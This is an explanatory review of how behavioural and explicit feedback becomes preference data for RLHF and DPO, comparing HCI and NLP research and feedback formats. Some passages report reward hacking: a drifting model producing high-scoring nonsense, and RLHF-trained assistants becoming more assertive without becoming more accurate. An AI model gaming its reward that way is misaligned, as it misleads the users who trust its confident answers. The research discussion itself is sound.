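# Behavioural signals as human preference data in HCI and NLP research

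## What preference data are and how models learn from them

Human preference data are records of which of several outputs from an AI system a person prefers. Developers use them to train models, especially chat assistants, and to judge whether a new model improves on an old one. Most of these records come from people asked to compare or rate answers. But people also show what they want while using an AI system, for example when they rephrase a question, rewrite a sentence, or read one paragraph twice and skip the next. Each of these actions is a behavioural signal, meaning anything a person does while using or judging an AI system that software or a sensor can record and that may indicate what they want.

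Two research fields collect such signals. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. Natural language processing (NLP) builds and studies programs that handle human language, including the large language models behind today's assistants. HCI researchers mostly want to understand the people they record using AI, while NLP researchers mostly want training data. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) drew this contrast from a review of work in both fields and also found that the two collect rather different signals.

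### One cover letter, many traces

Suppose a job applicant pastes a cover letter into an assistant and asks for a shorter version. The assistant shows two drafts and asks which is better. The applicant reads both, scrolls back to the first, picks it, rewrites one sentence by hand and then asks for a warmer tone. An interaction log, a time-stamped record of what a user and a system did, could include the scrolling, the choice, the edit and both requests.

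| What the applicant does | What a system could record | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a shorter letter | The request and the original letter | An instruction, with no judgement of any output yet |
| Reads two drafts | Time on each draft, scrolling speed, pointer path, gaze if there is an eye tracker | Implicit feedback |
| Scrolls back to the first draft | The moment of return and the passage then on screen | Implicit feedback |
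| Picks the first draft | The choice | Explicit feedback |
| Hesitates before picking | Seconds between the end of reading and the click | Implicit feedback |
| Rewrites one sentence | The sentence before and after, keystrokes, deletions, pauses | Implicit feedback |
| Leaves the other sentences alone | The unchanged text | Implicit feedback |
| Asks for a warmer tone | The wording and timing of the message | Implicit feedback, though a borderline case |
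| Works at a certain place and hour | Location, time, device, language setting | Context signal |

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a choice between two answers or a written comment. Implicit feedback is behaviour with some other purpose, from which a researcher infers a judgement. For example, if an applicant rewrites a sentence to get a better letter, a researcher can usually infer safely that the old sentence was worse. It is much less certain that scrolling back to a passage means approval, since people do this because they like the passage, because they lost their place or because it confused them. A context signal describes the user's situation, which may change the output they would prefer, but it does not show what they think of any output.

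The line between explicit and implicit feedback is less clear than the table suggests. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing classification in which explicit feedback is both consciously given and directly usable for training. The applicant typed the request for a warmer tone deliberately, but it contains no score or ranking, so it meets only the first condition. Shen and colleagues, however, classify conversation in natural language as explicit feedback. Classifying feedback by its purpose is more workable. The applicant wrote the message to get another draft, so their judgement that the current draft is too cold has to be inferred, and the feedback is implicit. It would be explicit if they had written "this one sounds stiff".

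All these signals are supposed to reveal a relative preference: for a given request, a person would rather have one output than another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since annotators may have good reason to favour one of two wrong answers. Shen and colleagues distinguish what a person's behaviour shows they prefer from what would be best for them, and note that people sometimes prefer things that harm them. For example, the applicant might pick the draft that flatters them most, and an employer might throw it away.

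Preference data are records that show which of several outputs a person prefers, either explicitly, as when the person clicks on one, or implicitly, as when the person edits one. Developers use these records to train or evaluate models.

### Who judges, and when

The applicant is a user, someone who wants the output for their own purposes. Much of the preference data behind language models has come instead from annotators, people whom a developer or its contractor recruits to judge outputs. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and gave them requests mainly from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to guess what each customer had meant and skipped requests that were too unclear.

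The paper acknowledges that what an annotator thinks a user intended may differ from what the user actually intended. An annotator comparing two shortened cover letters, for example, does not know the employer and has no job at stake. Annotators also disagree with each other. Any two of the contractors who produced the training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

In the learning stage, developers gather feedback and use it to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In the inference stage, people use the trained model. The applicant's three minutes belong to the inference stage, so nothing the applicant does then changes the model unless a developer keeps the log and later trains on it. Some products ask ordinary users to choose between two answers, as in the example. According to Lambert, those choices may help train the next model or only help the developer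 compare versions, depending on the application. Outsiders can seldom find out which. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

### From a choice to a score

A click on one draft shows only which version of one letter one person chose. To train a model that will write millions of other letters, developers need to generalise from such choices. They usually do this with a reward model, which is trained on preference data to score outputs by how much people would prefer them. Most reward models are language models with a small added layer that produces a single number instead of text.

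The bridge from choices to scores is a statistical model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength, a positive number, and sets the chance that a judge picks item A over item B equal to A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula in the form that machine learning uses:

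P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the first cover letter a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that the first letter would win 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 12 and 11 lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1. A score has no meaning by itself because the prediction depends only on the difference.

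Training uses the formula to look for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. If the applicant picks the first draft, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If they pick the second, the loss is −log(0.27), or about 1.31. The procedure then adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. The adjustment to the difference between the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected draft, so here the less expected choice changes the scores almost three times as much as the more expected one.

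Annotators can also rank more than two answers. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine answers to each request, then split each ranking into all the pairwise comparisons it implied, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model began to memorise its training data after one pass. Keeping the pairs from each request together prevented this. Separately, the team divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models predicted about 70% of those choices correctly, against 72% for contractors whose judgements had been in the training data. The contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate, which suggests that much of the remaining error was disagreement among people.

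The formula makes strong assumptions about that disagreement. If 100 annotators compare the two drafts and 60 choose the first, the best fit is a score difference of about 0.4. The difference would be the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent and chose almost at random, or if 60 strongly wanted a brisk letter and 40 strongly wanted a friendly one. In the first case, it hardly matters which draft the assistant produces. In the second, a large minority gets the wrong letter every time. A single score per output cannot represent the difference between these cases, nor can it represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

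### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to score a language model's answers automatically. For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote good answers to requests, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate them. The team then trained the reward model on contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 requests. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the language model drifted from its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people have compared, and a language model that drifts too far can produce nonsense that scores well. Contractors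 preferred the resulting answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but needs no separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the RLHF objective, reward minus the penalty for drift, and showed that the reward can be calculated from the model that best satisfies it. An answer's reward equals a constant β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the request. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels, and developers can train the language model directly on the pairs. With β at 0.1, if training has made the chosen letter ten times more probable and the rejected one ten times less probable, their rewards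 differ by 0.46 and the predicted preference for the chosen letter is 61%. Further training widens the gap. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better. Its usual weakness is that the pairs are fixed in advance and often come from an older or different model, whereas RLHF scores fresh answers as the model changes.

In the November 2026 edition, Lambert describes preference training as one part of a longer process that also includes imitating good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics. AI systems now supply many of the comparisons too, and the balance of human and AI judgements used to train the leading models is not public. But no program can check tone, style and other qualities that depend on the reader, such as whether a cover letter is warm enough, so developers still need some record of what people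 prefer.

### Behaviour that is not a comparison

Standard RLHF and DPO both learn from records that one answer was preferred to another for the same request. Only the click in the applicant's log has that form. Even explicit feedback often loses detail when developers convert it for training. Lambert describes early work in which annotators marked on an eight-point scale which of two answers they preferred and how strongly, and the researchers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training. A thumbs-up on a single answer involves no comparison, so developers must either find another answer to pair it with or use a different algorithm, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single judgements.

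Metz and colleagues treat other feedback as a measurement taken through an interface, which someone must then translate into a form that can update a reward model. The measurement depends on conditions that a preference pair alone omits, including how tired the person is and what the interface lets them do. Some translations look easy. When the applicant edits a sentence, it seems reasonable to record the new version as preferred to the old one. Others need an extra assumption. A developer could treat the draft with more reading time as the preferred one, but a clumsy draft also takes longer to read. Lambert warns developers against adopting such proxies, including page-view time, closing a tab and repeating a question, without asking how they interact with the setting in which they were collected.

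Developers have alternatives to converting a signal into a preference. They could use the finished letter as a demonstration, a record of a person doing a task, which a model learns to imitate without needing a rejected version. They could add the applicant's location or language setting to the model's input alongside the request, so that the comparison is between two letters for a reader in a particular place, such as Osaka or Leeds. They can also ignore a signal, which takes no work and avoids recording people's eye movements for no good reason.

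Preference data also have a timing problem, whatever their format. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) argues that preferences emerge through interaction and that current methods fail to capture this because they rely on static representations of preferences. The applicant may not have known that they wanted a warmer letter until they had read two cold ones and tried to fix a sentence. A comparison recorded a minute earlier would be accurate but would not include that wish. So for every kind of behaviour other than a direct choice, someone has to decide whether to turn it into "A beat B", use it in another way or drop it, and to do so they need evidence of what the behaviour indicates about the person's preferences.

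## What a review of 411 papers found about the two fields

The claim that HCI and NLP record different kinds of behaviour rests largely on a review that Shen and colleagues posted in 2024. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) then used the review in *Position* to argue that researchers should define what they mean by alignment, roughly the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Position* appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Both papers are mainly about how AI can fit people and how people adapt to AI. The comparison of signals takes up only a few paragraphs of the 2024 review, so the evidence for it is thinner than the size of the review suggests.

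### How the team chose and read the papers

The team started with 34,213 papers, nearly all from three digital libraries and dated between January 2019 and January 2024. They came mainly from four HCI conferences, the large NLP conferences and two machine learning conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut the number to 2,136. From these, the team kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers can put human values into numbers or which interfaces help people and AI work together.

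Another team would struggle to repeat the search. Shen and colleagues say that a paper passed if it contained at least one keyword, but their list includes common words such as "human" and "model". The search removed 94% of the papers at AI conferences, which such a loose rule is unlikely to do, so the actual rule was probably stricter. They also added some papers by hand, from AI ethics conferences and from the related work of papers they already had.

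Thirteen researchers read the papers. The lead author annotated all 411 from their abstracts and introductions. The other twelve each took a share, with HCI specialists reading HCI papers and NLP and machine learning specialists reading the rest. After the team settled on a set of categories, two people independently marked which categories each paper addressed, with an agreement of 0.78.

That figure is raw agreement, the share of marks that matched, with no correction for chance. Suppose a category applies to one paper in ten and two coders mark papers at random at that rate. They will agree on 82% of papers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both leave the category blank. If the category applies to half the papers, random marking gives only 50% agreement. So 0.78 could reflect careful coding of common categories or poor coding of rare ones, and readers can't tell which from a single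 figure for the whole scheme. The division of labour also means that some of the difference between the fields could come from how the two groups of specialists read. The lead author read every paper, which gives some protection against this.

### Three differences between the fields

The first difference is in what researchers record. According to Shen and colleagues, NLP and machine learning papers mostly collect numbers and natural language, while HCI papers use a wider range of graphical and multimodal signals, such as sketches and location. Of these two examples, only sketches can be feedback on an output, because location is a context signal.

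The fields also differ in when they collect signals. Ratings and rankings dominate the learning stage, while HCI studies of the inference stage show many other kinds of behaviour. Shen and colleagues see this as a mismatch between how developers build models and how people use them. For example, an annotator might rank two finished letters, while an applicant using the model might rewrite a sentence and ask for another draft.

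The difference between the fields may have more to do with the stage of work than with the field itself, though, because the two overlap heavily here. The NLP evidence comes mostly from building datasets, which requires something that converts easily into a score. The HCI evidence comes mostly from watching people use tools, where researchers record whatever people do.

Finally, NLP and machine learning use their records to train models, while HCI uses its records to understand people. The review's categories follow the same division. It lists recording and analysing user interactions as a way to evaluate how well people and AI work together, but not as a way for people to tell an AI system what they value.

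Shen and colleagues do not quantify these differences. Their figure comparing interaction techniques across fields and stages summarises common techniques and gives example papers, but neither its caption nor the discussion includes the number of papers in each field that used each technique. Their statement that NLP "primarily" uses numbers and text is their reading of the corpus. They do count papers for broader categories, and those counts support a related finding that far more work uses explicit feedback than implicit or simulated feedback. But the counts combine the fields, so we can't tell from them whether one field relies on explicit feedback more than the other.

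### What the review counts as feedback

Shen and colleagues list four explicit ways for people to specify values:

- principles or rules that a system should follow
- ratings and rankings
- conversation in natural language
- multimodal feedback, such as sketches, images and gestures

The review counts a stranger mixture of things as implicit feedback: options that a person discards, values that researchers infer from people's language, mental states that people or AI agents attribute to one another (theory of mind), and social relationships, which researchers might take from a social network. Simulated feedback, used when asking people is too expensive or impossible, covers programs that imitate human judgements, tests of how closely an output matches recorded human behaviour, and comparisons that researchers generate by rule and check afterwards.

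Discarding an option is the only item on the implicit list that is clearly something a person does while using a system. The list does not include pauses, keystrokes, edits or gaze. The explicit and implicit lists also overlap, because the applicant's click on the first draft both ranks it above the second and discards the second.

Shen and colleagues remark that NLP and machine learning researchers also look for implicit feedback, meaning judgements that people have not stated. They describe the difference between the fields as mainly one of medium. NLP researchers are likely to look for these judgements in text, while HCI researchers may also look at drawings or places.

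The lists cover more than preference data because the review is about values. For example, an applicant might give an assistant the principle "Never invent a qualification". A developer could train or prompt a model with it, but it isn't a record of which of two letters the applicant prefers.

### What the search left out

The team focused on language models and text, and excluded speech, mobile devices, wearables, physical interaction, accessibility and games, along with papers on art and design. HCI researchers collect many of their signals in these settings, such as location from phones, pulse from wristbands and drawings from designers. The review therefore probably understates the range of behaviour that HCI researchers record. HCI still came out as the more varied field, so the exclusions do not threaten that finding.

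The criteria do make the range of signals used in machine learning look narrower than it is, because they excluded papers on physical robots and on audio, video and image-based tasks. Researchers who train robots and other agents have used many signals besides numbers and text. Metz and colleagues, whose survey included robotics conferences, cite work with gaze, facial expressions, gestures, physical corrections and the electrical signals that the brain produces when a person notices an error. If the review had included such papers, the contrast between HCI and machine learning as a whole would probably have been weaker.

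For NLP alone, the contrast may well be stronger than the review suggests. Shen and colleagues merged NLP with machine learning because both fields develop and evaluate AI technologies, so an unusual signal in a machine learning paper makes the merged group look more varied even if no NLP researcher has used it. Their exclusion of NLP papers on specific traditional tasks, such as translation and text classification, has the opposite effect, because some of that work did learn from users. They also did not search the main conferences on web search and recommendation, where researchers have trained systems on clicks for decades.

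### The gap before chat assistants

An older survey, *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021), covers some of the missing NLP work. It reviews systems whose developers keep using human feedback to improve a model instead of training it once on a fixed dataset. Its overview table lists 20 examples from 2004 to 2020, including document classifiers, translation systems and chatbots.

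Some of these systems let people adjust the model directly, which they can't do by choosing between two finished answers. In a 2004 system, users could add or remove the text features a document classifier relied on, as well as label new documents. Several topic models, which sort a large collection of documents into themes, let users add or remove words within a theme or change how much each word counted.

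Wang and colleagues sorted the feedback into four types. Binary feedback, such as "like" or "dislike", is easy to collect but leaves out anything in between. Scaled feedback, such as a rating from 1 to 5, keeps some of that detail. Natural language conveys a person's meaning better than either but is harder for a machine to interpret. The last type is the counterfactual example, a text that a person has edited to show what would have to be different for the outcome to change.

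Researchers had used numerical feedback more than natural-language feedback. Wang and colleagues explain that a rating can go straight into a model's training objective, whereas a sentence of criticism must be interpreted first. One translation system, for example, used five-point ratings as its reward. They proposed speech and log data as future sources of feedback but warned that these would be noisy.

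It also found that NLP researchers had designed most of the systems, and called for more help from HCI because a badly designed interface is more likely to produce inconsistent, wrong or misleading feedback. These findings suggest that NLP's reliance on ratings predates RLHF for chat assistants and has a lot to do with convenience. The survey describes exceptions, including a 2018 translation system that learned from both implicit and explicit feedback. It is not fully independent support for the later review, since Diyi Yang is an author of both.

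### A finer way to classify signals

Researchers disagree about whether gestures are explicit or implicit feedback, as they do about conversation. Shen and colleagues list gestures as explicit, while Metz and colleagues list them as implicit. Two reviewers who each followed one of these schemes would classify the same paper on gestures differently, so their counts of implicit feedback would not be comparable.

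Metz and colleagues propose a framework that describes each signal along nine dimensions. They began with 18 papers on natural language feedback, added 22 on reinforcement learning, and revised the framework until it could classify all 141 papers in their final survey, which covered 2008 to 2024. Here is how three traces from the cover-letter example fit into the framework.

| Dimension | What it asks | Clicks on the first draft | Rewrites a sentence | Hesitates before clicking |
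|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does the person mean to evaluate, instruct or describe? | Evaluate | None of these | None of these |
| Expression | Is the judgement deliberate and directly usable? | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit |
| Engagement | Did the system ask for it? | Yes (reactive) | No (proactive) | Yes, as part of answering |
| Target relation | Does it concern one thing or compare several? | Relative | Relative | Unclear |
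| Content level | Is it about an output, a feature or the circumstances of the feedback? | Output | Output | Circumstances |
| Target actuality | Did the person see the target or imagine it? | Saw it | Saw the old sentence, imagined the new one | Saw it |
| Temporal granularity | How much of the output does it cover? | A whole draft | One sentence | Both drafts |
| Choice set size | How many values could it take? | Two | Practically unlimited | Any length of time |
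| Exclusivity | Is it the only source of feedback? | Yes, if the developer keeps only clicks | No | No |

The intent row for the edit is based on the applicant wanting a better letter, with any lesson for the model a by-product. Metz and colleagues generally treat corrections as instructions, but they also describe a similar case in which the owner of a household robot cleans something again after the robot has finished, with no clear intention of teaching it. If the applicant had edited the sentence to show the assistant how to write, the same keystrokes would count as instruction, and the log might look identical.

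The row for content level has the most practical consequence. Metz and colleagues suggest that thinking time can indicate how much a person knows, so they treat it as information about the feedback rather than a judgement of the output. In their scheme, the click becomes a value attached to a draft, and the hesitation becomes context for interpreting the click. A developer might give less weight to a slow choice, but that would assume the delay came from indifference, when it could also come from careful reading.

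Engagement affects which outputs receive feedback. When a system asks for judgements, the developer knows how it selected the outputs, but people who volunteer feedback choose the outputs themselves. Metz and colleagues note that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably reflects an unusually strong reaction, and that silence can mean agreement. The applicant may have left most of the letter alone because those sentences were fine, or because the deadline was close.

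Metz and colleagues also condense the standards in the literature into seven criteria for good feedback. Two concern the person giving it. Expressiveness is how fully the feedback conveys what they mean, and ease is how little effort it takes. Definiteness covers how clearly the system can identify what it has measured and how uncertain the measurement is. Context independence concerns how far the feedback's meaning depends on circumstances that may not be recorded. The other three criteria matter most for training. Precision covers accuracy and consistency, unbiasedness covers systematic distortions and preferences that drift over time, and informativeness covers how much a model can learn from the feedback.

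These criteria conflict. The applicant's click is easy and fairly definite, but the applicant can't use it to ask for "the first one, but warmer". The edit conveys more but takes more work. The hesitation takes no extra effort, but its meaning depends almost entirely on context. Metz and colleagues hypothesise that people will find instructions and descriptions more expressive than simple ratings, especially when the system performs badly or the person is an expert. Their framework lists properties for developers to check in each signal, but measuring how well a particular signal predicts someone's preferences requires an experiment with that signal.

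## Ratings, comparisons and written comments

Answers to explicit feedback questions depend on which question the developer asks, how the page is designed and who responds. Explicit feedback should still be the easiest behaviour to interpret, because a developer who asks which of two letters is better doesn't have to work out whether a pause meant approval.

### What developers ask and what they keep

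Six formats cover most explicit feedback on text. Here is how each would work with the cover letter.

| Format | Question | Record | Usual training use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two letters is better? | The request, both letters and the choice, sometimes with its strength | Train a reward model on the pair, or use it for DPO |
| Ranking | Can you put these four letters in order? | The request and the ordered letters | Split the order into pairs |
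| Numerical scale | How good is this letter, from 1 to 7? | One letter and a number | Train a reward model to predict the number |
| Thumbs up or down | Was this letter any good? | The conversation so far and one press | Train a model to predict the press |
| Marked spans | Which parts do you like or dislike? | The position of each part, a label and often a reason | Rewrite the disliked parts and pair the old text with the new |
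| Written critique | What is wrong with this letter? | Free text attached to a letter or a choice | Guide a rewrite, or explain the choice |

Reward models can be trained on ratings or comparisons, but the two use different loss functions. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) converted ratings from 1 to 7 into numbers between 0 and 1, then trained a reward model to reduce the squared difference between its output and the rating. For comparisons they used the Bradley-Terry loss, which needs a winner in each pair. They therefore had to discard the training pairs that their judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had called equal, which were about 47% of the total.

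The formats also differ in the time and preparation they require. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts judged paintings in both ways. Their median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds to rate a painting and from 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair. Yet comparisons took up 108 of the project's 115 hours, because a set of paintings contains far more pairs than paintings (100 paintings make 4,950 pairs). But the experts had to learn the rating scale. They previewed reference paintings before they started rating, and could look at them again at any time.

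### How much one judgement can carry

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit. There are 24 ways to order four items, so a ranking of four carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. The ranking settles six pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than 6 bits because some of them follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

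A rating on a seven-point scale can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, but only if annotators use all seven numbers equally often. About 80% of the ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected were above 4, which lowers the limit to 2.4 bits. Marking a passage in a text could carry much more. A 200-word letter contains 20,100 continuous passages, so marking one of them could carry up to about 14 bits.

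These limits only describe the record. What the record reveals about someone's preference depends on how often their answer matches it. If the two match with probability p, a comparison carries this many bits:

1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A comparison gives about 0.19 bit of information when p is 0.75 and 0.53 bit when p is 0.9. It gives none when p is 0.5, because the annotator's choices are then no better than chance. A developer would therefore need more than five comparisons at 75% accuracy to get as much information as from one error-free comparison.

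The calculation assumes that the person prefers one of the options, that each option is equally likely to be the preferred one before anyone asks, and that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Combining several judgements also requires their errors to be independent. If a reward model already predicts most choices, another choice adds less information than the formula gives.

Nobody can observe a person's true preference, but one way to estimate p is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that people preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons of AI answers. If each answer independently matches a stable preference with probability p, the two will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68% therefore gives a p of 0.8, or about 0.28 bit per comparison. Both true values could be lower, because a confident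 tone may sway someone the same way both times, making their answers consistent but wrong about their true preference.

The same study recorded how strongly people preferred an answer, which an ordinary comparison leaves out. People repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few choices it could be due to chance. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" choices.

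Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that there is often no preference to measure, because people answer without holding an opinion or make one up on the spot from whatever cues are available. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority judgement about harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show how many of the original answers reflected no existing opinion. Inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the rest, so removing them could change whose opinions count as well as reduce noise.

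### Two warnings from 2023

Two studies from 2023 describe problems that researchers are still working on. The models they tested are obsolete, but their findings about how people judge text are still useful.

Bansal and colleagues collected human ratings and comparisons of the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time. They converted the ratings into choices, so a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied. The converted ratings differed from the direct comparisons for 59% of the 500 pairs.

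The 59% figure overstates how incompatible the two formats are. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, and in only 14% did they produce opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one of the two labels was "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and comparisons is 63%. Changing the format therefore altered the labels about as much as changing the annotator did, so much of the 59% could be ordinary disagreement between people.

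Their second experiment is better evidence that format matters. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each request, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When they rated the answers instead, the model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5 points and the one trained on comparisons by 4.3, so the latter no longer had the lead.

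Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what affects a single quality score. One group of annotators rated answers from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. Refusals lowered the overall score most and factual errors much less, perhaps because an annotator can spot a refusal at a glance but has to check a fact.

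The team then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Ordinary annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. The missed errors show that confident wording misled people, though the correlation alone could mean that better answers sound more confident. An assistant trained on such scores could become more assertive without becoming more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, which was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality.

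### How the page changes the answer

Lambert writes that the effect of subtle interface changes on people's judgements is not well studied. A few recent experiments have started to measure it. For *DxHF* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues built a page that splits two long answers into separate claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar claims. In their main experiment, 160 people each judged five pairs of answers on this page and five on an ordinary one. Their judgements agreed with the labels in a public Anthropic dataset 61.6% of the time on the ordinary page and 66.3% on the new one, where each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average.

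Information grows quickly when accuracy is only a little above chance. By the formula above, the gain of 4.7 points raised the information each comparison carried about the dataset's label from about 0.04 bit to about 0.08.

However, that label is someone else's earlier judgement. The experiment shows that the new page made people agree more with previous annotators, which may or may not have brought them closer to their own preferences. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model behind the page could introduce bias through the claims it highlights. They don't recommend the design for judging tone, style or coherence.

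Other researchers have changed people's answers deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which people compared sequences of actions rather than chatbot answers. Changes to the interface and to people's training shifted the preferences they expressed, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. A developer whose algorithm assumes that people judge in a certain way could use such changes to bring their answers closer to that assumption. Two datasets can also differ because their makers used different interfaces.

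Instructions can also control how people read. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes the rules for 16 annotators who compared long reports. They had to note the query's requirements, read each report in full without comparing them, and then reread both side by side on four criteria before choosing. The aim was to stop them from deciding after a few paragraphs. But the dataset keeps only the choice and a reason of one to three sentences, so a model trained on it can't learn which passage changed an annotator's mind. The procedure is also less like ordinary use, since few job applicants would read two drafts this carefully.

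### Recovering the reason

If the applicant chooses the first letter, the record does not show whether they liked its opening, its length or the fact that it left out a gap in their employment. The simplest way to find out is to ask. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked what they liked and disliked in pairs of long answers, ticked reasons from a list and added comments if they wished. They then chose the better answer and explained why. This took 455 seconds per pair, against 419 for the choice alone. The difference was probably small because annotators had to read both answers carefully either way.

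Annotators marked almost five disliked passages per answer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then rewrote those passages one at a time, using the annotator's marks and reasons. Each version and the next formed a preference pair, with the newer one labelled as preferred. One annotated pair of answers therefore yielded about nine training pairs on top of the original choice.

The team trained the same Llama model on these pairs and, separately, on the ordinary choices. In tests with human judges, the model trained on the pairs scored 1634 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, and the other scored 1465. By the Elo formula, the higher-rated model would win about 73% of comparisons between the two, though the confidence interval runs from 51% to 81%. Training on pairs made from a single rewrite per answer also gave a higher score than training on ordinary choices, but that smaller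 difference could easily be due to chance.

There are two reasons for caution. Nobody checked that each rewrite was better than the version before it, and CH-Wang and colleagues note that a half-revised answer may be worse because its style is inconsistent. Annotators also almost never marked exactly the same passages, so most of the 14 bits a mark could carry reflect what one person happened to notice more than what readers in general want. But CH-Wang and colleagues say that the annotators were not asked to mark everything and might well have accepted one another's marks.

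When people choose between answers without being asked why, researchers can try to infer a reason. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two models. For each vote, they gave GPT-4o both answers and the winner, and asked it for preferences that could explain the result. It produced 4,469 different preferences, and the researchers grouped 89% of them into 21 categories. Clarity could explain 48% of votes, thoroughness 39%, accuracy 29% and conciseness 15%. Many votes fell into more than one category.

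As a check, 50 people read some of the same answers and picked likely reasons for the votes from a list. They chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8%. But other people had cast the original votes, so the raters were guessing too, and their agreement shows only that people find GPT-4o's reasons plausible. If a voter trusted an answer because it sounded confident, both GPT-4o and the raters might attribute the vote to clarity or accuracy.

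### Whose judgement it is

A preference pair usually doesn't show who made the choice, so a developer can't check whether a split vote comes from groups with different tastes. The PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, links judgements to the people who made them. About 1,500 participants from 75 countries answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a sliding scale. Researchers can check whether people who say they value accuracy give accurate answers higher scores, or whether a model that does well on average does badly with one group. PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, which makes them more like users than most annotators are, but they were taking part in a paid study rather than using the models for tasks of their own.

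Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* for learning directly from users, because annotators who follow a developer's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. They don't test this by having both groups judge the same answers, but they report that training a model to earn more heart reactions from users lowered its score from a reward model trained on annotators' choices. Users and annotators may want different things, or a heart may be a poor measure of what users want.

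### Who presses the button

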